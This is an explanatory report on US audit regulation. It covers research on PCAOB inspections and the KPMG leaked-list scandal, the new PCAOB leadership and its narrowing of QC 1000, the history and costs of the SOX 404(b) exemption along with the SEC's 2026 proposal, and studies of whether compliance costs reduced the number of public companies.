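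Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox studied audits of companies' internal controls. When inspectors reported more deficiencies in an audit firm's control audits, the firm afterwards issued more adverse opinions on controls, compared with its own earlier record and with other firms in the same year. The extra adverse opinions went to companies whose accounts turned out to contain errors, which suggests that the auditors were finding real problems and not just protecting themselves. Audit fees also rose, so clients paid for at least part of the improvement.

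DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC-registered clients left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley. Those that left had worse peer reviews and inspection reports than those that stayed, and were more likely to have avoided PCAOB inspection. Their former clients received more going-concern warnings from their next auditors. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections improved auditing partly by driving out weak firms. Some of the firms that left may have had too few listed clients to justify the cost of registering and complying. The departures also left small companies with fewer auditors to choose from.

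Aobdia used confidential PCAOB data to follow individual audits after inspection. When inspectors found a deficiency, auditors put more work into that client and into clients that had not been inspected. After a clean inspection, they did less work. Some of that reduction may be sensible, if a partner learns that certain tests are unnecessary. It is harder to defend if the partner takes a clean result as proof that the audit was sound, because inspectors read only parts of the file.

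### Working for the inspector

Academics who interviewed auditors got a more critical picture of inspections. In separate studies by Johnson, Keune and Winchel and by Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, auditors described documenting their work with the inspector in mind. Inspectors review the file rather than watch the audit, so an undocumented test counts for little, and an extra page of explanation may protect a partner better than an extra test. Glover, Prawitt and Taylor, three accounting professors, called the inspection model "inefficient and dysfunctional" in 2009.

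Documentation has some value, since an auditor who has to write down why an estimate is reasonable may notice that it isn't. Aobdia found that restatements and deficient audits tend to go together, which suggests that inspectors do more than reward tidy files. The interviews and the statistics are compatible if auditors do both more real work and more paperwork.

KPMG used leaked PCAOB information to prepare for inspections. Its inspection results had been worse than those of its main rivals, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB employee, who brought confidential documents with him, including a list of KPMG audits that the Board planned to inspect. Two other PCAOB employees were involved in later leaks. One joined KPMG, and the other, Jeffrey Wada, passed on lists in 2016 and 2017 while still at the Board. The 2016 list arrived after KPMG had signed its audit opinions but while it could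 still complete its files, and staff went back over the work papers of audits on the list. A KPMG partner reported the leak in early 2017. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed several people, including the head of its audit business. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leaks and over cheating on internal training exams.

A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, the KPMG partner then responsible for audit quality across the firm. The convictions were later thrown out because an appeals court held in another case that a regulator's confidential plans are not property under the fraud laws. That ruling did not clear anyone of using the lists.

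If a firm knows which audits the PCAOB will inspect, it can improve those few files and leave the others alone, which makes its deficiency rate a poor measure of its normal work. KPMG's interest in the lists suggests that its leaders thought avoiding deficiencies was worth serious risks. Research on inspections assumes that other firms respond to the same pressure honestly.

### New leaders at the PCAOB

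The House's 2025 plan to transfer the PCAOB's work to the SEC failed because the Senate's parliamentarian advised that it broke the rules for budget bills. The SEC then replaced nearly all the Board's leaders. Erica Williams, the chair, resigned in July 2025, and Demetrios Logothetis, a former EY partner, took over in February 2026. By August only one member remained from the previous board, George Botic, who had once run the inspection program.

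The SEC also cut the Board's 2026 budget to $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than in 2025, with pay cuts of 52 percent for the chair and 42 percent for the other members (SEC, 2026). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the fee that funds the Board "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers". According to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025), the Board also expected to employ fewer people.

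Disciplinary cases fell at the same time. The Board completed 37 in 2025, 27 percent fewer than in 2024 and the lowest number since 2021, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Brattle Group calculated in *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) that 84 percent of the year's actions, and 98 percent of the penalties, came before Williams resigned on July 22, which leaves about six cases for the remaining five months. The low number may not last, because any new leader needs time to settle in and the Board announced five specialized enforcement units in November 2026.

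On August 13, 2026, the PCAOB published its reports on the 2025 inspections of the six largest firms. Ho and Flook compared the results with those of the two previous years.

| Firm | Audits reviewed in 2025 | Deficient, 2023 | Deficient, 2024 | Deficient, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 64 | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 64 | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 64 | 18% | 16% | 9% |
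| Big Four combined | 256 | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 29 | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributed its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, was sceptical of the Big Four's improvement in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He put the odds that it arose by chance at 1 in 14,000, which he computed with an AI model and then checked. Based on the earlier trend, he would have expected a rate between 14 and 17 percent. He also noticed that the Board had dated all four reports the same day a year earlier, but this time it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. He suspected that firms had persuaded the Board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings. Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief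 accountant all came from EY, and Kramer wanted confirmation that they had stayed out of decisions about the firm. He acknowledged that his theory was speculation about a secret process.

His calculation rules out luck but not a change in which audits the inspectors picked. The fall also began before the new leaders arrived, and BDO and Grant Thornton improved as well. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), Botic said he was certain rates would come down again while inspections were still under way. That supports the direction of the change but not its size, which is what Kramer disputes. Kramer also complained that the Board had offered no analysis of the improvement. Six weeks later its staff published an update that found better audits at a broad range of firms in 2025, according to Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency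 Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026). Because the update came from the Board's own staff, it cannot resolve a suspicion about the Board. Restatements would be a more independent check, but companies may need several years to discover and announce them.

### From audit files to firms' own systems

Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's quality-control system, including hiring, training, partner pay, the choice of clients and the firm's own internal inspections. Inspectors have always reviewed these areas alongside the files. The new approach relies on a standard called QC 1000, which the previous board adopted in 2024. It requires firms to design a system around the risks to their audits, evaluate it every year and report the result to the PCAOB. The Board postponed the standard by a year because some firms faced obstacles that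 might be "insurmountable", according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Delays Implementation Of QC 1000 Until December 2026*.

The new board narrowed the standard before it took effect. Under changes the PCAOB (2026) adopted in September, firms that do no audits under its standards no longer have to design a system. A firm that finds a deficiency in one audit must look for similar ones elsewhere only if the problem left, or could leave, an opinion wrong or without enough evidence. Firms must keep their records for five years instead of seven. The SEC approved the changes on November 2 (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*), and the standard applies from December 15, 2026.

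The most disputed change removed the requirement that firms auditing more than 100 companies have an independent person review how they judged their own quality control systems. Logothetis argued that this reviewer would have an incentive to keep the firm happy, because the firm would choose and pay the reviewer and could remove them (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*). Jeffrey Mahoney of the Council of Institutional Investors, who advises the PCAOB on behalf of investors, had argued in a July comment letter that "some form of independent challenge is critical". Botic voted for the package but would have kept the reviewer at the five firms that audit more than 500 companies, where he doubted that cost was a serious obstacle.

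Logothetis's objection is good, but it applies equally to audits, since companies choose and pay their auditors. Congress kept the audit but had independent directors choose the auditor. Logothetis thought similar arrangements would be hard to create inside private accounting firms.

There is a case for inspecting audit firms' systems, because a flaw in training or supervision can affect all of a firm's audits and inspectors review only some of them. In 2025 they reviewed 256 of the thousands of audits the Big Four perform. Studies by Fung and colleagues and by Aobdia indicate that firms extend improvements to clients whose audits were not inspected. According to Cornerstone Research, 73 percent of the PCAOB's 2025 disciplinary cases about the performance of audits included alleged quality-control violations, so failures in particular audits and in systems often occur together.

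The research gives less support to reviewing fewer audit files. Every benefit researchers have measured came from a program that examined both, and no study isolates the part Logothetis wants to expand. Aobdia's results apply directly to file reviews, because auditors changed their effort according to what inspectors found in particular audits. Partners who expect fewer file reviews may have less reason to worry about them.

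Shifting the emphasis to systems would also take findings out of public view. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the PCAOB to keep criticisms of a firm's quality control private if the firm fixes them within 12 months, while deficiencies in individual audits go into the public part of the report. In Shroff's study, companies borrowed and invested more only after the Board published its report. Audit committees would lose some of the figures they now use to compare firms, and researchers would lose their most direct evidence on audit quality. The Board anticipated this problem and asked what its reports should contain under a system that concentrates on quality control, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

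It is also easier to make a written system look good than an audit. Auditors already described writing for the inspector, and reviewers of systems would depend even more on what the firm writes about itself. The partner in charge of audit quality at KPMG was among those who used the leaked lists. Andersen received a clean review of its quality-control system around the time of Enron's collapse, although the reviewer was a competitor rather than a PCAOB inspector.

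The evidence therefore suggests that system reviews would work best if the Board also inspected a regular sample of audit files to test them. If firms with highly rated systems did no better in randomly chosen files, the Board would know that its reviews were measuring paperwork rather than audit quality. It could also introduce the reviews at only some of the firms on the three-year schedule and keep the others under the old method for a time. This would allow a comparison like the one Gipper and colleagues used to study the introduction of inspections.

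## Auditor checks on internal controls and the small-company exemption

Under Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley, auditors of larger listed companies must check the internal controls as well as the accounts. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess the controls every year and publish their conclusion, and Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to examine the controls and publish its own opinion. Almost every company that files annual reports with the SEC must comply with 404(a), according to the SEC's *Amendments to the Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2019). Congress and the SEC have exempted more than half of them from 404(b), and in May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt most of the rest.

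### What the auditor adds

Suppose a manufacturer requires two managers to approve any payment above $50,000, so that nobody can send a large sum to a fake supplier alone. Under Section 404(a), the company's managers test whether staff follow the rule and report whether the controls as a whole worked at the end of the year. If they find a material weakness, they cannot call the controls effective.

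An ordinary audit of the accounts covers only part of this. The auditor must understand how the approval rule is supposed to work and confirm that the company has put it into practice, as the SEC (2026) explains in its latest proposal. The auditor need not test whether staff followed the rule all year, and can instead check the payments directly, for example by matching invoices to deliveries.

In a control audit, the auditor must test whether the rule worked. It might pick 40 large payments, look for both approvals on each, and find out who can change the $50,000 limit in the payment software. Suppose 3 of the 40 lack a second approval, but all 40 went to real suppliers. The accounts are right, so the company gets a clean opinion on them. The auditor must still judge whether the missing approvals could let a material error through, and if so, it must report that the controls are ineffective.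 Control audits need more planning, testing and quality review, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025).

The auditor's opinion covers the controls as they stand on the last day of the financial year. If the auditor finds missing approvals in June and the company fixes the problem by December, neither has to report a weakness. Studies that count disclosed weaknesses therefore miss some of the benefit of the audit. The SEC found that managers and auditors of covered companies report ineffective controls at nearly identical rates. The similar rates are weak evidence that the auditor adds nothing, because managers learn what the auditor has found before they publish their own report.

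Some critics think the law has the wrong focus. Cunningham, of the University of Delaware, told a House panel in 2025 that "compliance is not the same as accuracy", according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. He argued that Section 404 had led companies to spend too much on controls at the expense of the financial reports themselves.

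A 2023 study by Camélia Radu and Aline Segalin Zanella, summarized by GAO, partly supports him. Among companies that later had to restate their accounts, only 34 percent had received an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. Auditors had approved the controls of the other 66 percent. But adverse opinions are much rarer among covered companies in general. In recent years, about 5 percent of the largest companies and 16 percent of mid-sized ones reported a material weakness in any one year. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that adverse opinions are useful warnings that auditors often don't give when accounts are wrong.

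### How the exemption grew

The SEC applied Section 404 to larger companies from 2004 but repeatedly delayed it for companies with a public float below $75 million, on the grounds that they would find compliance harder. These smaller companies had to start publishing managers' assessments of their internal controls for financial years ending in December 2007. The SEC kept postponing the auditor checks for them until Congress made the exemption permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

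Dodd-Frank also required the SEC to study how to reduce the burden on companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million. SEC staff reported in 2011 that costs had fallen since the PCAOB simplified its standard for control audits in 2007, and advised against widening the exemption. Congress widened it anyway in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012, which exempted "emerging growth companies" for up to five years after listing. A company now qualifies if its annual revenue is below $1.235 billion, and it loses the status early if its float reaches $700 million.

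In March 2020 the SEC also exempted companies with a float below $700 million and revenue below $100 million. Many biotechnology companies qualify because they spend years developing a drug before they can sell it. The commissioners voted three to one, as Posner (2020) reported in *SEC's Carve-Out from SOX 404(b) for Low-Revenue Companies*. Managers of exempt companies must still assess the controls. The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) added a box to the front of the annual report that shows whether the report includes an auditor's opinion on the controls.

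Commissioner Allison Lee voted against the change. In the SEC's *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements*, she pointed to a chart that seemed to show investors reacting positively when low-revenue companies disclosed ineffective controls. She thought this odd result needed more scrutiny and objected that the public could not comment on it before the vote.

The table compares today's rules with the 2026 proposal, leaving out some transitional cases. Managers must assess the controls in every row.

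| Company | Auditor's opinion on controls today | Under the 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Float below $75 million | Not required | Not required |
| Float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue below $100 million | Not required | Not required |
| Float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Required, except for emerging growth companies | Not required |
| Float of $700 million to $2 billion | Required | Not required |
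| Float of $2 billion or more, filing reports for one to five years | Required | Not required |
| Float of $2 billion or more, filing reports for over five years | Required | Required |

### What control audits cost

Companies pay their auditor a single fee for the financial statement audit and the control audit, so their accounts do not show what the control audit costs. GAO estimated that cost by studying companies that had lost their exemption. It identified 539 that became subject to 404(b) between 2020 and 2022 and had not bought a control audit before, chose 102 of them at random and found fee data for 98.

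In the year companies lost the exemption, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay for a trial run. They rose by another $47,000 the year after, so most of the extra cost seems to recur every year.

GAO warned that these results may not hold for companies in general. Companies usually lose the exemption because they have grown, and growing companies pay more for audits anyway. When GAO controlled for revenue and year, fees were 19 percent higher at companies subject to 404(b). But every company in the sample changed status, so GAO had no comparison group that stayed exempt. Revenue is also only a rough measure of how much work a company's audit takes.

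Other estimates are lower. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon estimated in 2017 that 404(b) raised audit fees by 8.8 percent, or about $100,000 a year. They noted that the full cost, including consultants and the company's own staff, could be much higher. In 2019 the SEC estimated the total cost at $210,000 a year per company.

Companies often report far larger sums. The chief executive of Arcutis, which develops treatments for skin diseases, said at the House hearing that the company had spent $11 million on 404(b) to date. An audit committee member told GAO that the hours spent testing controls at one company had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, far faster than the company had grown. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that inspectors applied it in the same way.

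### Covered and exempt companies compared

Simple comparisons make exempt companies look worse. On average, about 42 percent of companies below the SEC's size thresholds reported a material weakness in a given year, against 16 percent of mid-sized covered companies. More than two-thirds of the smaller companies with a weakness in 2024 had reported one four years in a row, compared with about 30 percent of the mid-sized ones. But a company with two people in its finance department may be unable to have different people set up suppliers and pay them, whoever audits it.

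Restatement rates do not show the same gap. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5 percent of exempt companies, excluding emerging growth companies, issued material restatements each year, compared with 2.7 percent of mid-sized covered companies. Emerging growth companies had the highest rate, at 4 percent, though they are younger. But companies without a control audit may have more undetected errors, which restatement rates do not count.

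Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) accounted for company size by comparing companies just above the $75 million threshold, which began to comply in 2004, with those just below it, which did not. Because some companies had kept their float down to avoid the rule, he used each company's size before the rule took effect to predict whether it would have to comply. He found that Section 404 made reported earnings more conservative, which suggests that managers were inflating them less. It also raised audit fees considerably and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

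Iliev's result measures the effect of both parts of Section 404, though it is often cited against the auditor's check. In 2004 the companies below the threshold were exempt from the managers' assessment too. Some of the cost he found, and some of the improvement in earnings, would therefore remain if companies were exempt only from 404(b).

Evidence from share prices also suggests that the burden depends heavily on company size. Ivy Zhang studied the SEC's early announcements of delays, which gave some companies more extra time than others because their financial years ended on different dates. Among companies below the threshold, those with the longer delay gained 1.3 percent relative to those with the shorter one. The median company was worth $22 million, so the gain came to about $290,000, not much more than the SEC's estimate of one year's cost. Among larger companies, with a median value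 of $509 million, the difference was not statistically significant.

In *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?* (2011), William Kinney and Marcy Shepardson tried to separate the two parts of Section 404 by studying small companies that had to publish managers' assessments but did not need a control audit. These companies disclosed many more material weaknesses once the assessments began. Kinney and Shepardson concluded that a managers' report combined with an ordinary audit might give investors the same information more cheaply.

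The drawback of that alternative is that managers can miss a problem or decide not to report it. In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), Ge, Koester and McVay estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, based on about $73,000 per company a year. They also estimated that companies with undisclosed weaknesses lost $719 million in later earnings by not fixing them, and that share prices were too high by a total of $935 million until investors discovered the problems. The two losses overlap because share prices reflect future earnings, so adding them together would count some of the damage twice.

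Both the savings and the losses are uncertain. The savings estimate leaves out the time of managers and staff, so it understates the exemption's value. The loss estimate assumes that the companies would have earned more with better controls, but badly run companies tend to have both weak controls and low profits. Whatever the exact amounts, a size threshold saves money for every company below it, while the losses come from the minority that have control weaknesses and don't report them.

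### The 2020 change

The 2020 exemption is the best test of what happens when companies stop having control audits, because most earlier researchers studied companies that were starting them. In *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019) compared the newly exempt companies with those still covered. They first posted the paper while the SEC was considering the change and revised it in November 2024. Many of the newly exempt companies dropped the audit. According to the SEC, the researchers found no significant difference afterwards between the two groups in the material weaknesses that managers disclosed or in the quality of financial reporting.

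This supports the exemption, but the number of disclosed weaknesses can stay the same while controls get worse, because managers without the auditor's help may find a smaller share of a larger number of flaws.

The effects may also take years to appear. The companies had recently undergone control audits, so their procedures would not deteriorate at once, and restatements are slow to emerge. The study is still a working paper, and the period after 2020 includes the pandemic, though that affected both groups.

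Its largest limitation as a guide to the 2026 proposal is that it covers companies with little revenue. Such companies have few sales to misstate, and research has found that they restate their accounts less often than others. The companies that the SEC now wants to exempt are mostly larger, and many have substantial sales.

### Innovation and investment

Supporters of the exemption argue that companies will put the savings into research. *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* (Gao and Zhang, 2019) found that companies subject to Section 404 had significantly fewer patents and patent citations than companies that were not. Dambra and Gustafson found that newly listed companies invested more, and more efficiently, after the JOBS Act. That law loosened several rules for them at once, including those on executive pay disclosure and new accounting standards, so the change in investment may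 have had little to do with the control audit.

In *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Risk-Taking?* (2019), Ana Albuquerque and Julie Zhu used the delay for small companies to test whether Section 404 explained the fall in risky investment that other researchers had seen after 2002. They concluded, by contrast, that it did not. Both studies could be right, because one measured patents and the other measured investment. Better controls can also help a company invest, because managers who trust their own figures make fewer mistakes about which projects will be profitable.

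The money saved is probably too small to explain a large change in research. A company that spends $30 million a year on research would raise that budget by 0.7 percent if it added the whole $210,000 saving. A large change would be more plausible at a company spending $3 million, or if the audit mainly takes up managers' time.

### Why few exempt companies buy the audit

Exempt companies can still choose to have a control audit, but the SEC estimates that fewer than 6 percent did so in 2024. The share never exceeded about 7 percent between 2005 and 2011. The SEC takes this as a sign that most exempt companies think the audit costs them more than it is worth.

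That is a reasonable inference about the companies, but other people also benefit from reliable accounts. Suppose a control audit costs $210,000 a year and is worth $150,000 to the company and $100,000 to lenders, suppliers and investors who use its accounts to judge similar businesses. The audit is worth $250,000 in total, but the company will not buy it because its own benefit is less than the cost. The SEC acknowledges that companies may ignore benefits to others. Managers with something to hide have the strongest reason to decline an audit, and the SEC notes that some managers may avoid one for their own reasons even when their shareholders would gain.

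The lack of any large reward from investors explains the low share better than the cost of setting up the audit does. Setup cost cannot be the main explanation, because the companies exempted in 2020 had already paid it and many still stopped having the audit. If investors paid noticeably more for shares in companies with a control audit, well-run companies would buy one to stand out. Representatives of two credit rating agencies told GAO that a voluntary audit would increase their confidence in a company's reports, while another said it might not affect the rating.

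The figure is a poor guide to what larger companies would do, because almost all the companies it covers are small, newly listed or low in revenue. Large companies have more professional investors who could demand the audit, and they already have the staff and systems for it. On the other hand, a few of the companies that now buy the audit voluntarily may be preparing to lose their exemption.

### The 2026 proposal

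On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to require audits of internal controls only at companies that have had a public float of at least $2 billion for two years in a row and have filed reports for at least five years. The current threshold of $700 million covered about 18 percent of companies when it was set in 2005 and now covers 35 percent. The SEC estimates that the change would exempt 1,596 companies, about 58 percent of those that must now have the audit. The true number would be somewhat lower, because separate rules require banks above a certain size to have their controls audited.

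At the SEC's 2019 estimate of $210,000 a company, the savings would be:

1,596 × $210,000 = $335 million a year

If 6 percent of these companies kept the audit, the total savings would fall to about $315 million. The total depends much more on the cost per company. At the $100,000 in fees that Chaplinsky and colleagues estimated, the savings would be $160 million. At $759,000, a figure from an SEC survey that includes first-year costs, the savings would be $1.2 billion. The newly exempt companies are larger than those in most of the studies, so they probably pay more than $210,000 each. But companies that drop the audit may not recover the money they spent to set it up.

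The case for an exemption gets weaker as companies get larger. Saving $210,000 a year is worth about $2.1 million today at a discount rate of 10 percent. For a company with a float of $50 million, that is 4 percent of the shares' value. For a company with a float of $1 billion, it is 0.2 percent, so investors would lose overall if dropping the audit made the shares worth even 0.3 percent less. Researchers could hardly detect such a small change in share prices, so a study that found no harm at large companies would prove little.

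The SEC accepts that investors could bear costs. It expects some companies' controls would get worse over time, and it cites research linking weak controls to more restatements, more insider trading and a higher risk of fraud. In a 2017 study that GAO cites, auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of 127 frauds. Investors could lose some warnings like these.

Investors who trust a company's accounts less may also demand a higher return, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that the return investors required fell by about 1.5 percentage points when a company that had disclosed weak controls later received a clean opinion from its auditor. Part of that fall must come from the company fixing its controls rather than from the auditor confirming the fix.

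The SEC believes larger companies need the audit less because analysts and big investors watch them closely and their controls are usually better. It concedes in a footnote that their controls may be better partly because auditors have been checking them. If so, the low rate of weaknesses at these companies supports keeping the audit.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but urged the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form. One of his objections is that the five-year rule would exempt some very large companies. GE Vernova, an energy equipment company that separated from General Electric in 2024, has a public float of $144 billion and already has its controls audited. It would become exempt because it has filed its own reports for less than five years. GE HealthCare, with a float of $34 billion, and Reddit, with $21 billion, would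 also become exempt. Georgiev suggested letting such companies keep their present status and setting a much shorter waiting period for large businesses that split off from listed ones.

The SEC had anticipated part of this problem, since it asked the public whether the largest new companies should have control audits sooner. It defends the wider exemption on the grounds that the companies still covered would account for 93.5 percent of the market's total float. Georgiev replied that this is the wrong measure, because securities law is concerned with what matters to investors in each company, not across the whole market.

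Georgiev also doubted that the SEC has the power to make this change. Dodd-Frank exempted companies outside two size categories and left the SEC to define those categories, but he questioned whether that power extends to exempting most of the companies Congress meant to cover. He was also not convinced that lower costs would bring more companies to the stock market, which is the SEC's main reason for the proposal. The comment deadline was July 20, 2026, and the rule was still a proposal when he wrote two days later.

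## Whether compliance costs drove companies off US public markets

The number of American companies on the stock exchanges has halved since 1997. The SEC hopes that its proposal *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) will persuade more companies to list their shares and stay listed. It names the cost of regulation as one of the reasons that companies stay private. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) illustrated the growth in paperwork with proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote. IBM's grew from 30 pages in 2000 to 113 in the most recent, and Coca-Cola's from 39 to 109.

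A company that finds the rules too expensive can stay small enough to be exempt, stop reporting to the SEC while its shares still trade, sell itself to private owners, or never list. Researchers have studied all four responses, mostly in the years just after Sarbanes-Oxley.

### How far the numbers fell

The size of the decline depends on which companies are counted. According to HSF Kramer, which used SEC staff data, 9,208 domestic companies reported to the SEC in 2009 and 5,466 did in 2024. The SEC's proposal counts companies that file the standard annual report, Form 10-K, except issuers of asset-backed securities. In *The Number of Operating Companies Listed on Nasdaq and the NYSE*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, counts only domestic operating companies on the main exchanges.

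| Count | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic companies that report to the SEC | 9,208 (2009) | 5,466 (2024) | −41% |
| Companies that file Form 10-K | 6,996 (2004) | 5,976 (2024) | −15% |
| Domestic operating companies on the main exchanges | 7,451 (mid-1997) | 3,657 (end of 2025) | −51% |
| The same, since early 2013 | 3,631 (early 2013) | 3,657 (end of 2025) | +1% |

The first two counts include many businesses that most people would not call public companies. *Counts of Reporting Issuers Subject to the Securities Act of 1933* (Ivanov, Pessin and Sheen, 2025) counts 8,351 reporting issuers in 2023, including foreign ones. Of these, 768 were issuers of asset-backed securities and 570 were shell companies with little or no business. Others report only because they have sold bonds to the public.

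The 2009 peak may also partly reflect a change in filing forms. Until March 2009, companies with revenue and public float both below $25 million could file a shorter annual report, Form 10-KSB, according to the *Form 10-KSB Files Dataset*. The SEC's *Reporting Issuer Statistics* does not list Form 10-KSB among the forms that its staff now count. If the staff counted earlier years the same way, many small companies entered the figures only when they switched to Form 10-K. That would help explain why the total for all issuers rose from 9,656 in 2004 to 10,598 in 2009, as LexBlog reported, even though the Act's most expensive requirements had already begun.

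Ritter's series is a better guide, and it shows the fall beginning five years before Sarbanes-Oxley. World Bank figures, which use a slightly different definition, show about 8,100 listed domestic companies in 1996, 6,200 at the end of 2001 and 4,100 in 2012. Nearly half of the fall therefore came before the Act. Something else must have started the decline, though the Act may have prolonged it.

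### Staying under the threshold

Companies with a float below $75 million never had to have an auditor check their internal controls. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) tested whether companies deliberately stayed below that line. It compared exempt companies with others that already had to comply and had a market value below $150 million. The second group had little reason to shrink, because until December 2005 a company that had crossed the line could become exempt again only if its revenue and float both stayed below $25 million for two years.

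The researchers compared the two groups before the Act, from 1999 to 2001, and again from June 2003 to the end of 2005. Exempt companies began to invest less than the others, pay more cash to shareholders and reduce the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter of their financial year. The SEC's rules measure float on the last day of that quarter, so a low share price then helps a company stay exempt. The incentive was weaker at companies further below the threshold, as one would expect if the threshold was the cause. Gao and colleagues did not try to establish whether managers were saving shareholders money or protecting their own privileges.

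Some companies may have reduced their reported float without actually shrinking. Float excludes shares held by insiders, and companies have some discretion over whom they treat as insiders. A 2016 study by Gao found that companies likely to face higher compliance costs classified more shares as insider-held, according to Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*.

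Dharmapala estimated how common such behaviour was by looking for bunching, an unusual number of companies just below a threshold. Suppose that without any rule, each $1 million band of float around the $75 million threshold would contain 100 companies. A company at $75.4 million can get under the threshold if its directors buy $500,000 of shares from outsiders. A company at $79 million would have to remove more than $4 million, which may cost more than complying. If 50 companies from the first band above the threshold and 20 from the second move to the band just below it, that band will hold 170 companies, a bunching of 70.

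To estimate how many companies the rule had moved below the $75 million threshold, Dharmapala collected floats from annual reports for 1993 to 2015. He fitted a smooth curve to the number of companies in each band of float from $50 million to $150 million, leaving out the bands near the threshold. After Sarbanes-Oxley, the curve predicted 1,121 observations (one company in one year) between $66 million and $75 million. The actual number was 151 higher, an excess of 13 percent. He found no bunching before the Act, and it virtually disappeared after 2009, perhaps because control audits had become cheaper once the PCAOB simplified its standard in 2007.

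Companies may comply with an expensive rule because shrinking to avoid it would cost even more, so weak bunching does not prove that a rule is cheap. Dharmapala acknowledges this but cites accounting research suggesting that companies can manage their float without prohibitive expense. He therefore doubts the widespread claim that the burden is large. Companies that stay small to avoid a rule are still public, so bunching shows how much companies disliked the rule but cannot explain why so many disappeared from public markets.

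### Going dark and going private

A company with fewer than 300 shareholders on its register can usually stop reporting to the SEC, which is known as going dark. Companies with many more investors can qualify, because a broker that holds shares for thousands of customers may appear on the register as one shareholder. The shares leave the exchange but can still trade over the counter, where buyers have much less information.

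Christian Leuz, Alexander Triantis and Tracy Wang found a sharp rise in companies going dark after 2002 and attributed most of it to Sarbanes-Oxley. Many of these companies were in financial trouble or had poor prospects, so the extra cost of compliance mattered to them. But share prices fell by about 10 percent on average when companies announced the decision, whereas cost savings alone should have raised them. Investors may have taken the announcement as a sign of worse trouble than they had known about, or feared what managers would do without scrutiny. The researchers found support for both explanations, including signs that some controlling insiders wanted to protect benefits they drew from the company.

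In a going-private deal, by contrast, a buyer buys the outside shareholders' shares. Ellen Engel, Rachel Hayes and Xue Wang found a modest increase in these deals after the Act. Shareholders of small companies, and of companies in which insiders owned a large stake, gained more from the deal announcements than similar shareholders had before the Act. This is consistent with buyers sharing the savings on compliance with them. However, borrowing was cheap in these years and private equity funds were raising large sums, so many of the deals might have happened without the Act.

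Ehud Kamar, Pinar Karaca-Mandic and Eric Talley dealt with this problem by comparing American companies with foreign ones. They studied acquired companies and asked whether the buyer was private or public. Easy credit should have raised private buyers' share of takeovers abroad as well, so only an extra rise in the United States would point to the Act. They found that small American companies became more likely to sell to private buyers in the first year after the Act, relative to foreign ones, but that there was little effect on larger companies.

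Their test depends only on the type of buyer, so it would miss companies that sold themselves to a listed competitor because of the Act. Even so, the three studies broadly agree that the Act pushed some small companies, many of them weak, off US public markets, and that the effect was strongest soon after it passed.

### Companies that never listed

Far fewer companies have gone public since 2000. Xiaohui Gao, Jay Ritter and Zhongyan Zhu counted an average of 310 initial public offerings (IPOs) a year from 1980 to 2000 and 99 a year afterwards. IPOs of small companies fell by more than 80 percent.

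IPOs were scarce after Sarbanes-Oxley passed in 2002, but they had already fallen sharply in 2000 and 2001, when technology shares crashed. Gao, Ritter and Zhu found very little evidence that regulation was to blame. Small companies that went public had been getting less profitable for years, and the drop in IPOs was too large for compliance costs to explain. IPOs also did not recover after the SEC and the PCAOB relaxed the internal control rules in 2007, although this is weak evidence because the financial crisis soon followed.

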